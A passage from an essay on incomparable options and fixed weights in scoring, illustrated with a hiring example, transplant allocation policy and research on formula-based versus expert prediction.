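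Information theorists have long worked with one-way scores. Hack and colleagues' main example is the uncertainty of a probability distribution, where one distribution is clearly more uncertain than another if it results from moving probability from more likely outcomes to less likely ones. Compare three outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with three that have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The most likely outcome has a higher probability in the first distribution, but the two most likely outcomes together have a higher probability in the second (0.9 against 0.8), so neither distribution is clearly more uncertain. Shannon entropy, the most common measure, is 1.37 bits for the first and 1.36 for the second. Rényi entropy of order 2, another standard measure, reverses the order, at 1.18 and 1.25 bits. Both measures are useful and agree with every clear case, but neither settles which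 of these two distributions is "really" more uncertain.

### Three lists from one partial order

Suppose that Ana-plus is better than Ana, both are better than Cleo, Ben is better than Cleo, and no other pair is ranked. An employer who needs a total order can always get one, because every partial order extends to a total order that keeps all the existing rankings and adds one for each unranked pair. Edward Szpilrajn published this theorem in 1930.

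A simple procedure proves the theorem for a finite pool. We find a candidate with nobody better in the pool, rank that candidate first, and repeat with those who remain. Such a candidate always exists. If everyone had someone better, moving from each candidate to a better one would eventually lead back to an earlier candidate, which is impossible because "better than" cannot run in a circle.

At the first step both Ana-plus and Ben qualify, so someone or something has to pick. Cleo always comes last, and Ana-plus always precedes Ana, but Ben can take any of the first three places. Three total orders therefore fit the facts, and a weighted sum can produce each of them with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6:

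| Total order | Weight on productivity |
|---|---|
| Ben, Ana-plus, Ana, Cleo | 0.4 to about 0.488 |
| Ana-plus, Ben, Ana, Cleo | about 0.488 to 0.5 |
| Ana-plus, Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0.5 to 0.6 |

At the boundaries, two candidates have the same total. The employer sees one of these lists and isn't told that two others would have fitted equally well. If Ben-plus also applies, there are six possible lists. If ten successive improvements of Ana and ten of Ben also apply, and every Ana is still unranked against every Ben, there are 705,432.

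An employer can still recover the original partial order from the lists together by keeping only the rankings that appear in all three. The first and third lists are enough, because Ben's position relative to both Ana and Ana-plus differs between them.

### A margin for close calls

An employer could use a single score and treat candidates within a certain margin as too close to call. R. Duncan Luce studied this arrangement, known as a *semiorder*, in 1956. One option counts as better only if its score exceeds the other's by more than a fixed amount. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe it as a model of imperfect discrimination. It suits someone who can't taste the difference between two cups of coffee with nearly the same amount of sugar. Economists still use related models. In one from *Identifying Behavioral Types*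 (2026), a person can distinguish two options only if they are at least a certain number of places apart in an underlying order.

At *w* = 0.5, a margin of 0.2 correctly leaves Ana-plus and Ben unranked, since their totals differ by only 0.1. But Ana-plus and Ana also differ by 0.1, so the margin leaves them unranked too, even though Ana-plus dominates Ana. A margin of 0.05 would rank Ana-plus above Ana, but also above Ben. Because the two differences are equal, no margin can rank Ana-plus above Ana and leave Ana-plus and Ben unranked.

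Different scores could avoid this. With a margin of 1, the employer could give Ana 0, Ben 0.75 and Ana-plus 1.5. But suppose Ana-plus improves again, to 9.4 for productivity, and is still neither better nor worse than Ben. Her new score has to be more than 1 above her previous score, which has to be more than 1 above Ana's. Ben's score would then have to be within 1 of both Ana's score and the new one, which is impossible because those two are more than 2 apart.

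A more serious problem is that a margin treats comparisons as hard when the candidates' scores are close. Ana and Ben are hard to compare because they are so different. At *w* = 0.55, Ana leads Ben by 0.4, while Ana-plus leads Ana by only 0.11, even though Ana-plus and Ana are easy to compare.

A better version of the reply combines the margin with dominance, so that one candidate is better if she dominates the other or if her total is higher by more than the margin. At *w* = 0.5 with a margin of 0.2, this rule classifies every pair among Ana, Ana-plus, Ben, Ben-plus and Cleo correctly, and the resulting order is transitive. However, the rule needs the separate attributes as well as the score, so using it means accepting that the score alone was not enough. It also misses some easy trade-offs. If Ana-plus's team spirit were 3.99 instead of 4, she would no longer dominate Ana, and her lead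 would fall within the margin. The rule would leave the pair unranked, although few employers would hesitate to give up 0.01 points of team spirit for 0.2 points of productivity.

Margins are an appropriate way to handle measurement error. If the same CV scores 71 one day and 74 the next, a two-point difference between candidates should carry little weight. This uncertainty is about what the score should be, and it would exist even if every candidate were better than, worse than or equal to every other.

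### One interval for each candidate

A fixed margin is equivalent to giving every candidate an interval of the same length, but the lengths can also vary. One candidate is better than another if her whole interval lies above the other's, and the pair is unranked if the intervals overlap. This is Gert's rule, except that the employer can choose the intervals freely instead of deriving them from a range of weights.

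Intervals can represent these four candidates if Cleo gets 0 to 1, Ana 2 to 3, Ana-plus 4 to 5, and Ben 2 to 5. Ana-plus's interval is then above Ana's, Ben's overlaps with both, and Cleo's is below the other three.

Now Ben-plus applies. He is better than Ben, so his interval must start above 5, but then it lies above Ana's and Ana-plus's too, and he is not better than either of them. Redrawing the intervals won't help, because four requirements conflict:

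- Ana-plus is better than Ana, so the bottom of Ana-plus's interval is above the top of Ana's.
- Ana and Ben-plus overlap, so the top of Ana's interval is at least as high as the bottom of Ben-plus's.
- Ben-plus is better than Ben, so the bottom of Ben-plus's interval is above the top of Ben's.
- Ben and Ana-plus overlap, so the top of Ben's interval is at least as high as the bottom of Ana-plus's.

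Taken in order, these imply that the bottom of Ana-plus's interval is above itself, which is impossible. The mathematician Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that a finite partial order has an interval representation of this kind unless it contains two improving pairs, such as Ana and Ana-plus, and Ben and Ben-plus, where neither member of one pair is ranked against either member of the other. This pattern is not unusual, because anyone who finds the small-improvement argument convincing for Ana should find it equally convincing for Ben.

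Chang uses much the same reasoning against Gert. When two items have overlapping intervals, one item's interval reaches at least as high as the other's. If that item improves, its new interval must lie wholly above its old one, and so wholly above the other item's interval too. That item therefore cannot improve at all without becoming better than the other.

Chang then looks for a better rule for comparing intervals and proves that, given some plausible assumptions, only one leaves room for parity. Under this rule, one item is better than another if both ends of its interval are at least as high as the other's and the intervals differ. Two items are on a par if one interval lies strictly inside the other. The rule handles the totals for weights from 0.4 to 0.6 well. Ben's totals run from 6.2 to 6.8, inside Ana's range of 6.0 to 7.0, so the two are on a par. Ben-plus's totals run from 6.28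 to 6.92, inside the ranges of both Ana and Ana-plus, so Ben-plus is on a par with each of them.

However, the rule does badly with an applicant who scores 4 for productivity and 9 for team spirit, the reverse of Ana's scores. That applicant's totals also run from 6.0 to 7.0, so the rule makes the two equal. But Ana gets 7.0 at the weight where the other applicant gets 6.0, and 6.0 where the other gets 7.0. The rule misses this difference because the interval includes only the highest and lowest totals, not the weights that produced them.

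An employer could still try other intervals, but Chang objects that no intervals fit some sets of items. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of apple and orange might taste better than either alone but not better than pineapple, and the same might hold for the other two mixtures. Of the three plain juices' intervals, one must have the highest top and one the highest bottom. Any mixture better than both of those juices will also have a higher top and bottom than the third, so the rule makes it better than the third juice, contrary to Chang's example. She concludes that no reasonable interval model can represent parity, and she notes that people who think such items are incomparable face the same difficulty.

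### Several scores at once

The top and bottom of an interval work like two scores, and comparing the juices takes three. In general, we can use as many scoring functions as the case requires. In a *multi-utility representation*, one candidate is at least as good as another exactly when every function in a set gives her at least as high a score. She is better if at least one of those scores is also higher. If one function gives her a higher score and another gives her a lower one, the pair is unranked.

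For the hiring example, two weighted sums are enough:

| | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Ana-plus | 6.08 | 7.12 |
| Ben | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| Ben-plus | 6.92 | 6.28 |
| Cleo | 4.60 | 4.40 |

The five candidates form ten pairs. Ana-plus beats Ana in both columns, Ben-plus beats Ben in both, and all four beat Cleo in both. Each of the other four pairs matches Ana or Ana-plus with Ben or Ben-plus, and is unranked because each candidate is ahead in one column. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 don't change these results, because a candidate who is ahead at both ends of the range is also ahead everywhere between them. The applicant with Ana's scores reversed would have 7.0 and 6.0, and so would be unranked against Ana.

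According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), Özgür Evren and Efe Ok showed that a set of scores like this exists for every *preorder*, meaning any relation "at least as good as" that is transitive and counts everything as at least as good as itself. Hack and colleagues give a simple construction that uses each candidate in turn as a benchmark. Everyone at least as good as the benchmark gets a 1, and everyone else gets a 0. With Ana as the benchmark, Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0. With Ben as the benchmark, their scores are reversed. Ana-plus scores at least as high as Ana on every benchmark, and higher when Ana-plus is the benchmark.

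The theorem has little practical use, because the employer must already know how every pair compares before writing down the benchmark scores. It shows that numbers can represent an unranked pair, but it doesn't identify which pairs are unranked. Weighted sums are more useful because a few judgements about weights determine many comparisons.

They can also handle risk, if the totals are a fair guide to which gambles the employer should accept. Suppose Ana has an even chance of accepting an offer, and the job goes to Cleo if she declines. Ben is certain to accept. The gamble on Ana averages 5.3 at *w* = 0.4 and 5.7 at *w* = 0.6. Ben scores higher at both weights, with 6.8 and 6.2, so offering him the job is better even though he and Ana are unranked. If Ana's chance of accepting rises above about 69%, the gamble scores higher than Ben at *w* = 0.6 but still lower at *w* = 0.4, so the two offers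 become unranked.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001) that, under certain technical conditions, preferences over gambles have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. The most important of these is *independence*: if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture better. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's tastes in mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy independence, but it is much more plausible for gambles, where only one of the outcomes will happen. McCarthy and colleagues also show that the usual continuity assumption doesn't guarantee a suitable set of functions in some infinitely complex cases, but no pool of job applicants is anywhere near that complex.

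The impossibility proof therefore supports less than some people have concluded from it. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that machine learning requires an objective function that compresses a problem into a single number, and that hard choices show human values are not always open to "quantitative representation". Goodman is right about the single number, but the table above is quantitative and represents all five candidates correctly, although it does not determine which of Ana-plus and Ben-plus to choose.

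A set of functions can represent only transitive judgements, so it can't fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study of choice under uncertainty, finds signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences. The set also has exact boundaries. An employer who can't defend a weight of exactly 0.5 may find it just as hard to defend a range that stops at exactly 0.6. Anyone who shares Broome's view that "better" is vague will expect the boundaries to be blurred.

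The representation also doesn't show why a pair is unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives two interpretations of the functions. They could be the possible future tastes of one person who is unsure what those tastes will be, or the utilities of several people who make up a single decision maker. Rabinowicz would interpret them as permissible preferences. The same two columns could describe Ana and Ben whether they are incomparable or on a par.

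### What choices reveal

An employer who wants to know whether Ana and Ben are tied or unranked might look at recruiters' choices. Economists often infer preferences from choices, but Wang points out that the classic theory of revealed preference leaves no room for incommensurability because it assumes completeness. On that theory, a recruiter who hires Ana when she could have hired Ben shows that she thinks Ana is at least as good. Danan notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that this inference is no longer straightforward without completeness. The recruiter may have found the two impossible to rank and hired Ana because she had to hire someone.

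Choices from several pools can reveal more than a choice from one. Suppose a recruiter names everyone she would be willing to hire. She names both Ana and Ben when they are the only candidates, but only Ana-plus and Ben when Ana-plus joins the pool. This pattern violates the usual consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Because she was willing to hire Ana when Ben was available, and is willing to hire Ben from the larger pool, the axiom requires her to be willing to hire Ana from the larger pool too.

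*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) replaces the axiom with a weaker one. Under the new axiom, the recruiter must name Ana only if, for each person she does name, she would hire Ana from some pool that includes that person. She would never hire Ana when Ana-plus is available, so her choices satisfy the weaker axiom.

Eliaz and Ok also propose a test for indifference. Someone is indifferent between two options if she has no strict preference between them and they compare the same way with every other option. The recruiter prefers Ana-plus to Ana but not to Ben, so she is undecided between Ana and Ben, not indifferent. This is in effect the small-improvement test applied to choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply it to someone whose choices vary. If she picks Ben over Ana half the time, Ben over Ana-plus half the time, and Ana-plus over Ana every time, no complete and transitive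 preference fits her choices, and indecision is the natural explanation.

This test depends on who else has applied. If only Ana, Ben and Cleo are in the pool, Ana and Ben compare in the same way with Cleo, so the recruiter counts as indifferent between them. When Ana-plus applies, the recruiter counts as undecided, although her view of Ana and Ben hasn't changed. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) also shows that if some transitive but incomplete preference explains a set of choices, then one that obeys the rule for telling indifference from indecision explains them too. The choices therefore can't confirm that the rule separates the two correctly.

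Another problem is that Ok and Tserenjigmid's version of the test depends only on whether a person ever picks an option, not on how often. A recruiter who chose Ana over Ben 99 times out of 100 would therefore count as having no strict preference. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that a slip or a change of mood might better explain the hundredth choice, and they treat the test only as a necessary condition.

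Experiments haven't settled how common indecision is. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Complete preferences explained the choices of 100 people reasonably well, and 83 of those 100 were apparently indifferent between at least two options. The incentives encouraged people to select a whole menu only when they were indifferent between everything on it, but the argument for this assumes complete preferences. Someone who couldn't compare a bookshop card with a supermarket card might also have selected both. *Identifying choice correspondences* reports an experiment with four paid tasks. Complete preferences accounted for 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences or a just-noticeable difference explained no more.

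The results look different when people are free not to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some participants could defer a decision. Among those who departed from the standard model mainly by deferring, transitive but incomplete preferences explained most people's behaviour better than complete ones did. Deferral isn't conclusive evidence of incomplete preferences either, since a person may defer because she is tired or hopes to learn more. But an undecided recruiter who has to name one candidate every time can't defer, and her record will look the same as that of a recruiter who thought the two candidates exactly equal and picked one at random.

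## What do fixed weights decide, and who chose them?

A recruiter who can't rank Ana and Ben still has to hire one of them. With a weighted sum, the choice depends on the weight *w* given to productivity, which is fixed before either applies. Ana ranks first if *w* is above 0.5, and Ben ranks first if it is below. Since moving *w* past 0.5 reverses the ranking without any change in Ana or Ben, whoever sets *w* decides which of them is chosen.

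The weight is easier to judge in the original units. One point of productivity stands for 20 orders a week, and one point of team spirit stands for 0.4 on the rating from former colleagues. A full rating point is therefore worth 50(1 − *w*)/*w* orders, which is 50 at *w* = 0.5, 75 at *w* = 0.4 and about 33 at *w* = 0.6. Ana handles 80 more orders a week than Ben, but her rating is 1.6 lower, so choosing her gains exactly 50 orders for each rating point lost. An employer should hire Ben if they would give up 60 orders for a rating point, and Ana if they would give up only 40. An employer who can only place the figure between 33 and 75 hasn't chosen between them, but the formula needs a single number, so someone has to choose a more exact figure than the employer can give.

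The exact weight hardly matters for other pairs, since any weight over a sixth ranks both Ana and Ben above Cleo. It matters most for the pairs that the employer finds hardest to judge.

### How a weak applicant can change the winner

The calculation so far used fixed ranges for orders and ratings. Many systems instead rescale each attribute so that the lowest applicant gets 0 and the highest gets 1. An applicant's score can then depend on who else applies, even though the rescaling looks harmless and equal weights on the rescaled attributes look fair.

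With Ana, Ben and Cleo in the pool, productivity runs from 4 to 9, so Ana gets 1, Ben 0.2 and Cleo 0. Team spirit runs from 4 to 8, so Ana gets 0, Ben 1 and Cleo 0.25. With equal weights, Ben beats Ana by 0.6 to 0.5. If Cleo withdraws, productivity runs only from 5 to 9, Ben's 0.2 falls to 0, and he and Ana tie at 0.5. If someone with 5 for productivity and 3 for team spirit then applies in Cleo's place, Ana beats Ben by 0.6 to 0.5, even though both of them dominate the new applicant.

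| Pool | Ana | Ben | Third applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo (4 and 5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| Ana, Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Ana, Ben, an applicant with 5 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Decision analysts call it *rank reversal* when adding or removing one option changes the order of two others. Here, a hidden change in the exchange rate causes it. Cleo's low score widens the productivity range from four points to five, so each point counts for less. With Cleo in the pool, "equal weights" amount to *w* = 0.44 on the original scales.

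Other methods that measure applicants against the pool, such as using percentiles or dividing each value by the total for all applicants, carry the same risk. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear demonstrated the problem in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular decision method that divided values by their total. Ranking by dominance avoids rank reversal. A weighted sum also avoids it if the employer fixes the ranges and weights before seeing the pool, because each total then depends only on that applicant's own attributes.

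Other applicants' results can help an employer judge what a good result is, which is a possible defense of the pool-based method. If an employer doesn't know whether 180 orders is a lot, Cleo's 80 is useful information. But the employer should still have that information after Cleo withdraws.

### Asking for an exchange rate

The obvious way to find a weight is to ask an employer how important productivity is. People will readily answer "55%", but the figure means nothing until they know which range of productivity it covers. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa instead derived weights from trade-offs between definite amounts in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. *Swing weighting* is a simple procedure in this tradition:

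1. The employer imagines an applicant at the bottom of both ranges, with no orders and a rating of 1.
2. The employer says which improvement would be more valuable, raising orders to 200 or raising the rating to 5. Suppose it is the orders. That "swing" gets 100 points.
3. The employer says how much the other swing is worth by comparison, perhaps 80 points.
4. Dividing by the total gives weights of 100/180, or 0.56, for productivity and 0.44 for team spirit.

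Ana then comes first, by 6.8 to 6.3. If the employer raises the top of the productivity range from 200 orders to 300 but keeps the weight at 0.56, Ana's productivity score drops from 9 to 6 and Ben's from 5 to 3.3. Ben now wins by 5.4 to 5.1, although nobody's views have changed. Repeating the questions for the new range prevents this. If 200 orders are worth 100 points and each order counts the same, 300 orders are worth 150. The weight then rises to 0.65, and Ana leads again.

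Swing weighting gives the employer a meaningful question to answer, but the answer can't be more exact than the employer's judgement. An employer who hesitates between 70 and 110 points in the third step could give productivity a weight anywhere from 0.48 to 0.59, and either candidate could win within that range.

### Tuning until the results look right

Engineers often skip such questions. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang told an Oxford audience in February 2025 that many technologists assign weights to several criteria, sample the outputs, and adjust the weights until the results are acceptable.

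One example is the self-driving car whose software chooses a path by its weighted total. Wang reports that engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and that much of the research studies how sensitive the planner is to the weights and which ranges work reliably across driving conditions. The purpose is practical, and Wang says nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about risk. They still determine how the car trades risk against time. Suppose overtaking a cyclist would save ten seconds and add a one in ten million chance of a collision. The car overtakes only if its weights give a collision a smaller penalty than 100 million seconds (about three years) of delay, a figure its engineers may never have considered.

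Tuning also leaves a range of possible weights. If an engineer checks that Ana and Ben both rank above Cleo, every weight over one sixth passes both checks. More test cases narrow the range only where the people checking the outputs have a view. If they can't say whether Ana should rank above Ben, neither order will look wrong to them, and the final weight may depend on the weight the engineer started with.

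### A price for distance

Weights are easier to see in transplant policy, because US officials publish and debate them. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail the liver policy mentioned earlier, which scores candidates by medical urgency minus a penalty of λ for each nautical mile from the donor hospital, so λ is the exchange rate between urgency and distance.

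If λ were 0.02, a patient 500 miles away would need ten more points of urgency than a patient at the donor hospital to get the same score. At λ = 0, distance has no effect on the score.

A variant of the rule rounds distance to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location don't decide who gets a liver. This helps with most pairs of patients, but it makes some small differences matter more. Patients at 26 and 74 miles both count as 50 miles away, while a patient at 76 miles counts as 100. With λ at 0.02, the two miles between 74 and 76 count as much as one point of urgency.

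The team also tried two measures of urgency: MELD, the established score for severe liver disease, and OPOM, a machine-learning prediction of whether a patient would die or leave the waiting list within three months. In simulations under the existing distribution policy, using OPOM instead of MELD reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year. This improvement came from better prediction and didn't require anyone to decide how much distance should matter.

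As Wang describes the study, the researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They could then eliminate any policy that another one dominated. Among the rest, fewer deaths might come with less equal access, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers. Setting λ by its consequences is much better than guessing, since people can see what they are trading. But two of the remaining policies could be an unranked pair, so this approach moves the hard choice from individual patients to whole policies.

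### Strict priority, and weights taken from the past

Under *strict priority*, one attribute decides the ranking, and the next counts only when candidates tie on the first. US lung allocation policy used to work roughly this way. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system divided patients into six zones by distance from the donor hospital and ranked everyone in a nearer zone above everyone in a farther one. A patient 251 nautical miles away with an urgency-based score of 90 out of 100 ranked below a patient within 250 nautical miles with a score of 30.

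Strict priority implies an extreme exchange rate, even though it appears to do without weights. If productivity has strict priority in hiring, an applicant with 181 orders and the worst possible rating ranks above Ana, who has 180. Strict priority is hard to defend when both qualities matter, but more plausible when the first consideration is a requirement. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes the bioethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to put principles of justice, such as equal treatment regardless of ethnicity, above producing the most benefit. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, suggests a compromise for livers, which is to maximise the expected benefit without passing over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. Someone still has to decide what counts as a high risk.

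Stewart and colleagues wanted to replace the lung zones with a points system that stayed close to existing policy. They took 6,466 rankings for adult donors from 2018, each with about 400 patients, and estimated the weights that best reproduced them. In the resulting formula, 25 points on the 100-point medical scale are worth 143 nautical miles. If both patients have the donor's blood type, one at 251 miles with a medical score of 90 gets 2.85 points and ranks above one at 200 miles with a score of 50, who gets 1.61. The old rules ranked them in the opposite order. Overall, the new rankings agreed closely with the old ones, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

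Fitting past decisions works well for finding out what a policy has done on average, but it is a weaker source of values. The exchange rate here is particularly odd because the old policy never let a sicker patient in a farther zone overtake a healthier one in a nearer zone, so nobody had judged that 25 points of medical priority were worth 143 miles. The figure came from fitting a smooth formula to rules with sharp boundaries.

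Which attribute matters most depends on the range of values considered, as in swing weighting. Stewart and colleagues found that distance was the most important attribute, measuring importance by the most points that an attribute could add or remove. Distance ranged up to 4,415 miles, so it could change the score by 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for medical priority. Over the first 250 miles, it changes the score by only 1.75 points, less than half the effect of medical priority.

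Since March 2023, the US has ranked lung patients with a weighted sum. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, who helped to design it, report in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that people usually agree about which attributes to include but argue about the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which is responsible for US transplant policy, consulted widely, including through a public exercise in which people prioritised the attributes against one another (OPTN, 2020). Committees had traditionally simulated a few sets of weights, discussed the results and tried again. Developing a new kidney policy this way took about a decade and more than 30 simulated options. Papalexopoulos and colleagues reversed the process by having policymakers state the outcomes they want and using software to search for weights that would produce them.

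The chosen weights soon changed. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that the network's board has raised the weight on efficient placement, which depends on distance, from 10% to 15% by emergency action. Officials were worried about organs going to patients out of the official order. The weight on expected survival on the waiting list fell from 25% to 23.6%, and other weights fell in proportion. Placement efficiency now has 59% more weight relative to waiting-list survival, but the percentages alone don't give the new exchange rate because the proposal also changes how distance earns points. Doctors and patients objected in public comments, and several said that the specialist lung committee had unanimously opposed the change.

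### Do weights carry over to new cases?

Chang objects to tuning a system on some cases and trusting it in others. She argues that a measurable stand-in for a value cannot keep tracking that value across a wide range of circumstances. Her example, in Cheng's account, is an algorithm that looks for CVs like those of current staff. It might pick out good workers for a while, but it can also mark people down simply because they don't resemble the staff demographically.

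Applied to weights, the objection is that an attribute's importance depends on its context. An employer might be right to treat a rating point as worth 50 orders in a warehouse where people mostly work alone, but wrong to use the same rate for a team of four who share every task. The rate could also change within one job. If the team already has three people like Ana, someone like Ben may be worth more than before. Weights that produced sensible results for the first ten vacancies could then fail for the eleventh, even if the arithmetic is correct.

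Decision analysts can accept much of this. A weighted sum is appropriate only if the rate of exchange between two attributes stays the same whatever the candidates' levels on those attributes or any others in the formula, and analysts are supposed to check that it does. If the first few points of team spirit matter more than the last few, they can replace the straight-line scale with a curve. If the new job is different, they can ask the swing questions again. On this view, a weight is an openly stated judgement that other people can criticise and revise. A recruiter who decides by feel also makes trade-offs, but nobody can inspect them. The lung dispute supports the analysts, because patients could see which percentages had changed and complain about them.

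This reply works best for public policies with published weights. An applicant usually can't see the weights in a hiring system, and a trained model such as the one pymetrics used may not have any that a person could read. The reply also supports stated weights in general without showing that one exact weight is right. Wang argues that even if all ethics experts agreed completely about values, they might conclude that several sets of weights were acceptable and none was uniquely correct. Changing *w* from 0.48 to 0.52 would then replace one acceptable weight with another, and Ana would get the job instead of Ben.

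### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for fixed weights comes from research on prediction. Psychologists distinguish *mechanical* combination, in which a formula turns test scores and other information into a prediction, from *clinical* or holistic combination, in which an expert makes the prediction by judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

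The central work for hiring and university admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues. It covers 25 samples from 17 studies. The figures below are average correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
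|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage in predicting job performance is large, and the comparison was fair to the experts, who knew the jobs and organisations and in many studies had more information than the formula used. But some samples are small, several of the studies are decades old, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical correction. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, at 0.74 against 0.54.

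Kuncel and colleagues point to inconsistency as the reason experts do worse with the same information. An expert may give a lot of weight to past achievements for one applicant and very little for the next. When researchers estimate the average weights behind an expert's judgements and apply them mechanically, the resulting model usually predicts better than the expert.

This is a problem for the objection from context. If experts changed their weights because they noticed what mattered in each case, their judgements should contain useful information that the formula missed. Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite found little or none. They also know of no evidence that changes in jobs have made formulas obsolete. So within one kind of job, and for the outcomes these studies measured, adjusting the weights for each applicant seems to do more harm than good. The results are weaker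 evidence about whether weights that work for one kind of job would work for a very different one.

The results also don't show that the formulas used the right weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that linear formulas predict well even when their weights are far from ideal, as long as each attribute counts in the right direction. Several formulas in the meta-analysis gave every measure equal weight. In one study of 141 people, the predictions of such a formula had a correlation of 0.28 with job performance, compared with 0.16 for the assessors' group judgement.

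The weights matter little to accuracy, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that productivity and team spirit are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount in a large pool. Totals at *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.6 then have a correlation of 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. If the best linear formula weights both attributes equally and its predictions have a correlation of 0.44 with performance, moving the weight to 0.4 or 0.6 lowers that correlation only to 0.43. An employer would barely notice the difference in staff quality, but the choice between those two weights determines whether Ben or Ana gets the job. Dawes's point therefore supports using a formula, but makes it harder to claim that the formula's ranking shows which of two close competitors is better.

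Predicting an outcome, as with the sales forecasts for Ana and Ben, is also different from judging a candidate overall. The best formula for predicting next year's orders might put 0.9 of the weight on productivity, while the best one for predicting whether colleagues will stay might put 0.2 on it. However accurate both are, the employer still has to decide how many orders a colleague's staying is worth. Predicting supervisors' ratings instead doesn't avoid the problem, because supervisors have their own views about how much each quality should count, and the formula will tend to reproduce those views.

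The lung score illustrates the same gap. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation (2026)*, a review of early results, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new system, with no loss in short-term survival after transplant. These results are strong reasons to prefer the new system to the old one, but they don't establish whether placement efficiency should have had 10% of the weight or 15%.

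### The same weights for everyone

Consistency also matters for fairness. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss when an employer may favour an applicant from an underrepresented group. One of their conditions is a *formally equal assessment*, in which the employer judges everyone by identical criteria, with one model and one cut-off. Fixed weights and ranges make this condition easy to meet. A recruiter who values team spirit highly for one applicant and ignores it for the next fails it, even if she means well. A system with separate models for different groups also fails it.

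Separate cut-offs fail it too. Sahlgren and Laitinen add that separate cut-offs imply different weights for the attributes. That claim seems too strong, because lowering one group's cut-off by half a point has the same effect on who passes as adding half a point to each member's total. It doesn't change how much extra productivity makes up for a given shortfall in team spirit.

Sahlgren and Laitinen's discussion of Finnish law shows how a precise score can distort a question about fairness. The law allows an employer to choose someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". Suppose Ben belongs to such a group and *w* is 0.55, so that Ana leads him by 6.75 to 6.35. Sahlgren and Laitinen point out that if the two are on a par, an employer who chooses Ben isn't hiring a worse candidate. Anyone who takes the totals literally will think the employer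 is doing so for the sake of equality. Ana's 0.4-point lead is an example of what they call "quasi-precision", because it comes from the choice of 0.55. At 0.45, Ben would have led by the same amount.

Another approach to fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The system then needs a measure of similarity, which has its own weights. Whether Ben is more similar to Ana or to Cleo depends on how much a difference in productivity matters compared with a difference in team spirit. Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest relying on a varied group of people for such judgements, in the hope that their biases will differ.

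Fixed weights guarantee only that the employer applies the same trade-off to everyone. If many employers buy the same system with *w* set at 0.55, an applicant with Ben's scores will lose to one with Ana's at every company. Ten recruiters whose weights ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 would be less consistent, and some would hire the applicant with Ben's scores.

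## When may a coin flip settle the choice?

At *w* = 0.5 Ana and Ben both score 6.5, but the software still has to list one of them first. Many sorting routines, including Python's built-in one, leave tied items in their original order, so Ana goes first if her application came earlier in the file. Alphabetical order, another common rule, favours the same people at every vacancy. The program could also break the tie with a second attribute. Using team spirit would put Ben first, which amounts to setting *w* slightly below 0.5. Or the program could draw a random number for each applicant.

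Employers rarely need any of these rules, because fine-grained scores rarely tie. Suppose 2,404 applicants, the average per position in the pymetrics records, have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. Neighbours on the list are then about 0.004 apart on average, so who gets the last interview often depends on the third decimal place. If the software keeps six decimals, the chance of an exact tie for that interview is roughly 1 in 8,000. Rounding errors can also break ties between totals that are mathematically equal. Most programs calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so an applicant with those scores on two attributes outranks one with 0.3 and 0.

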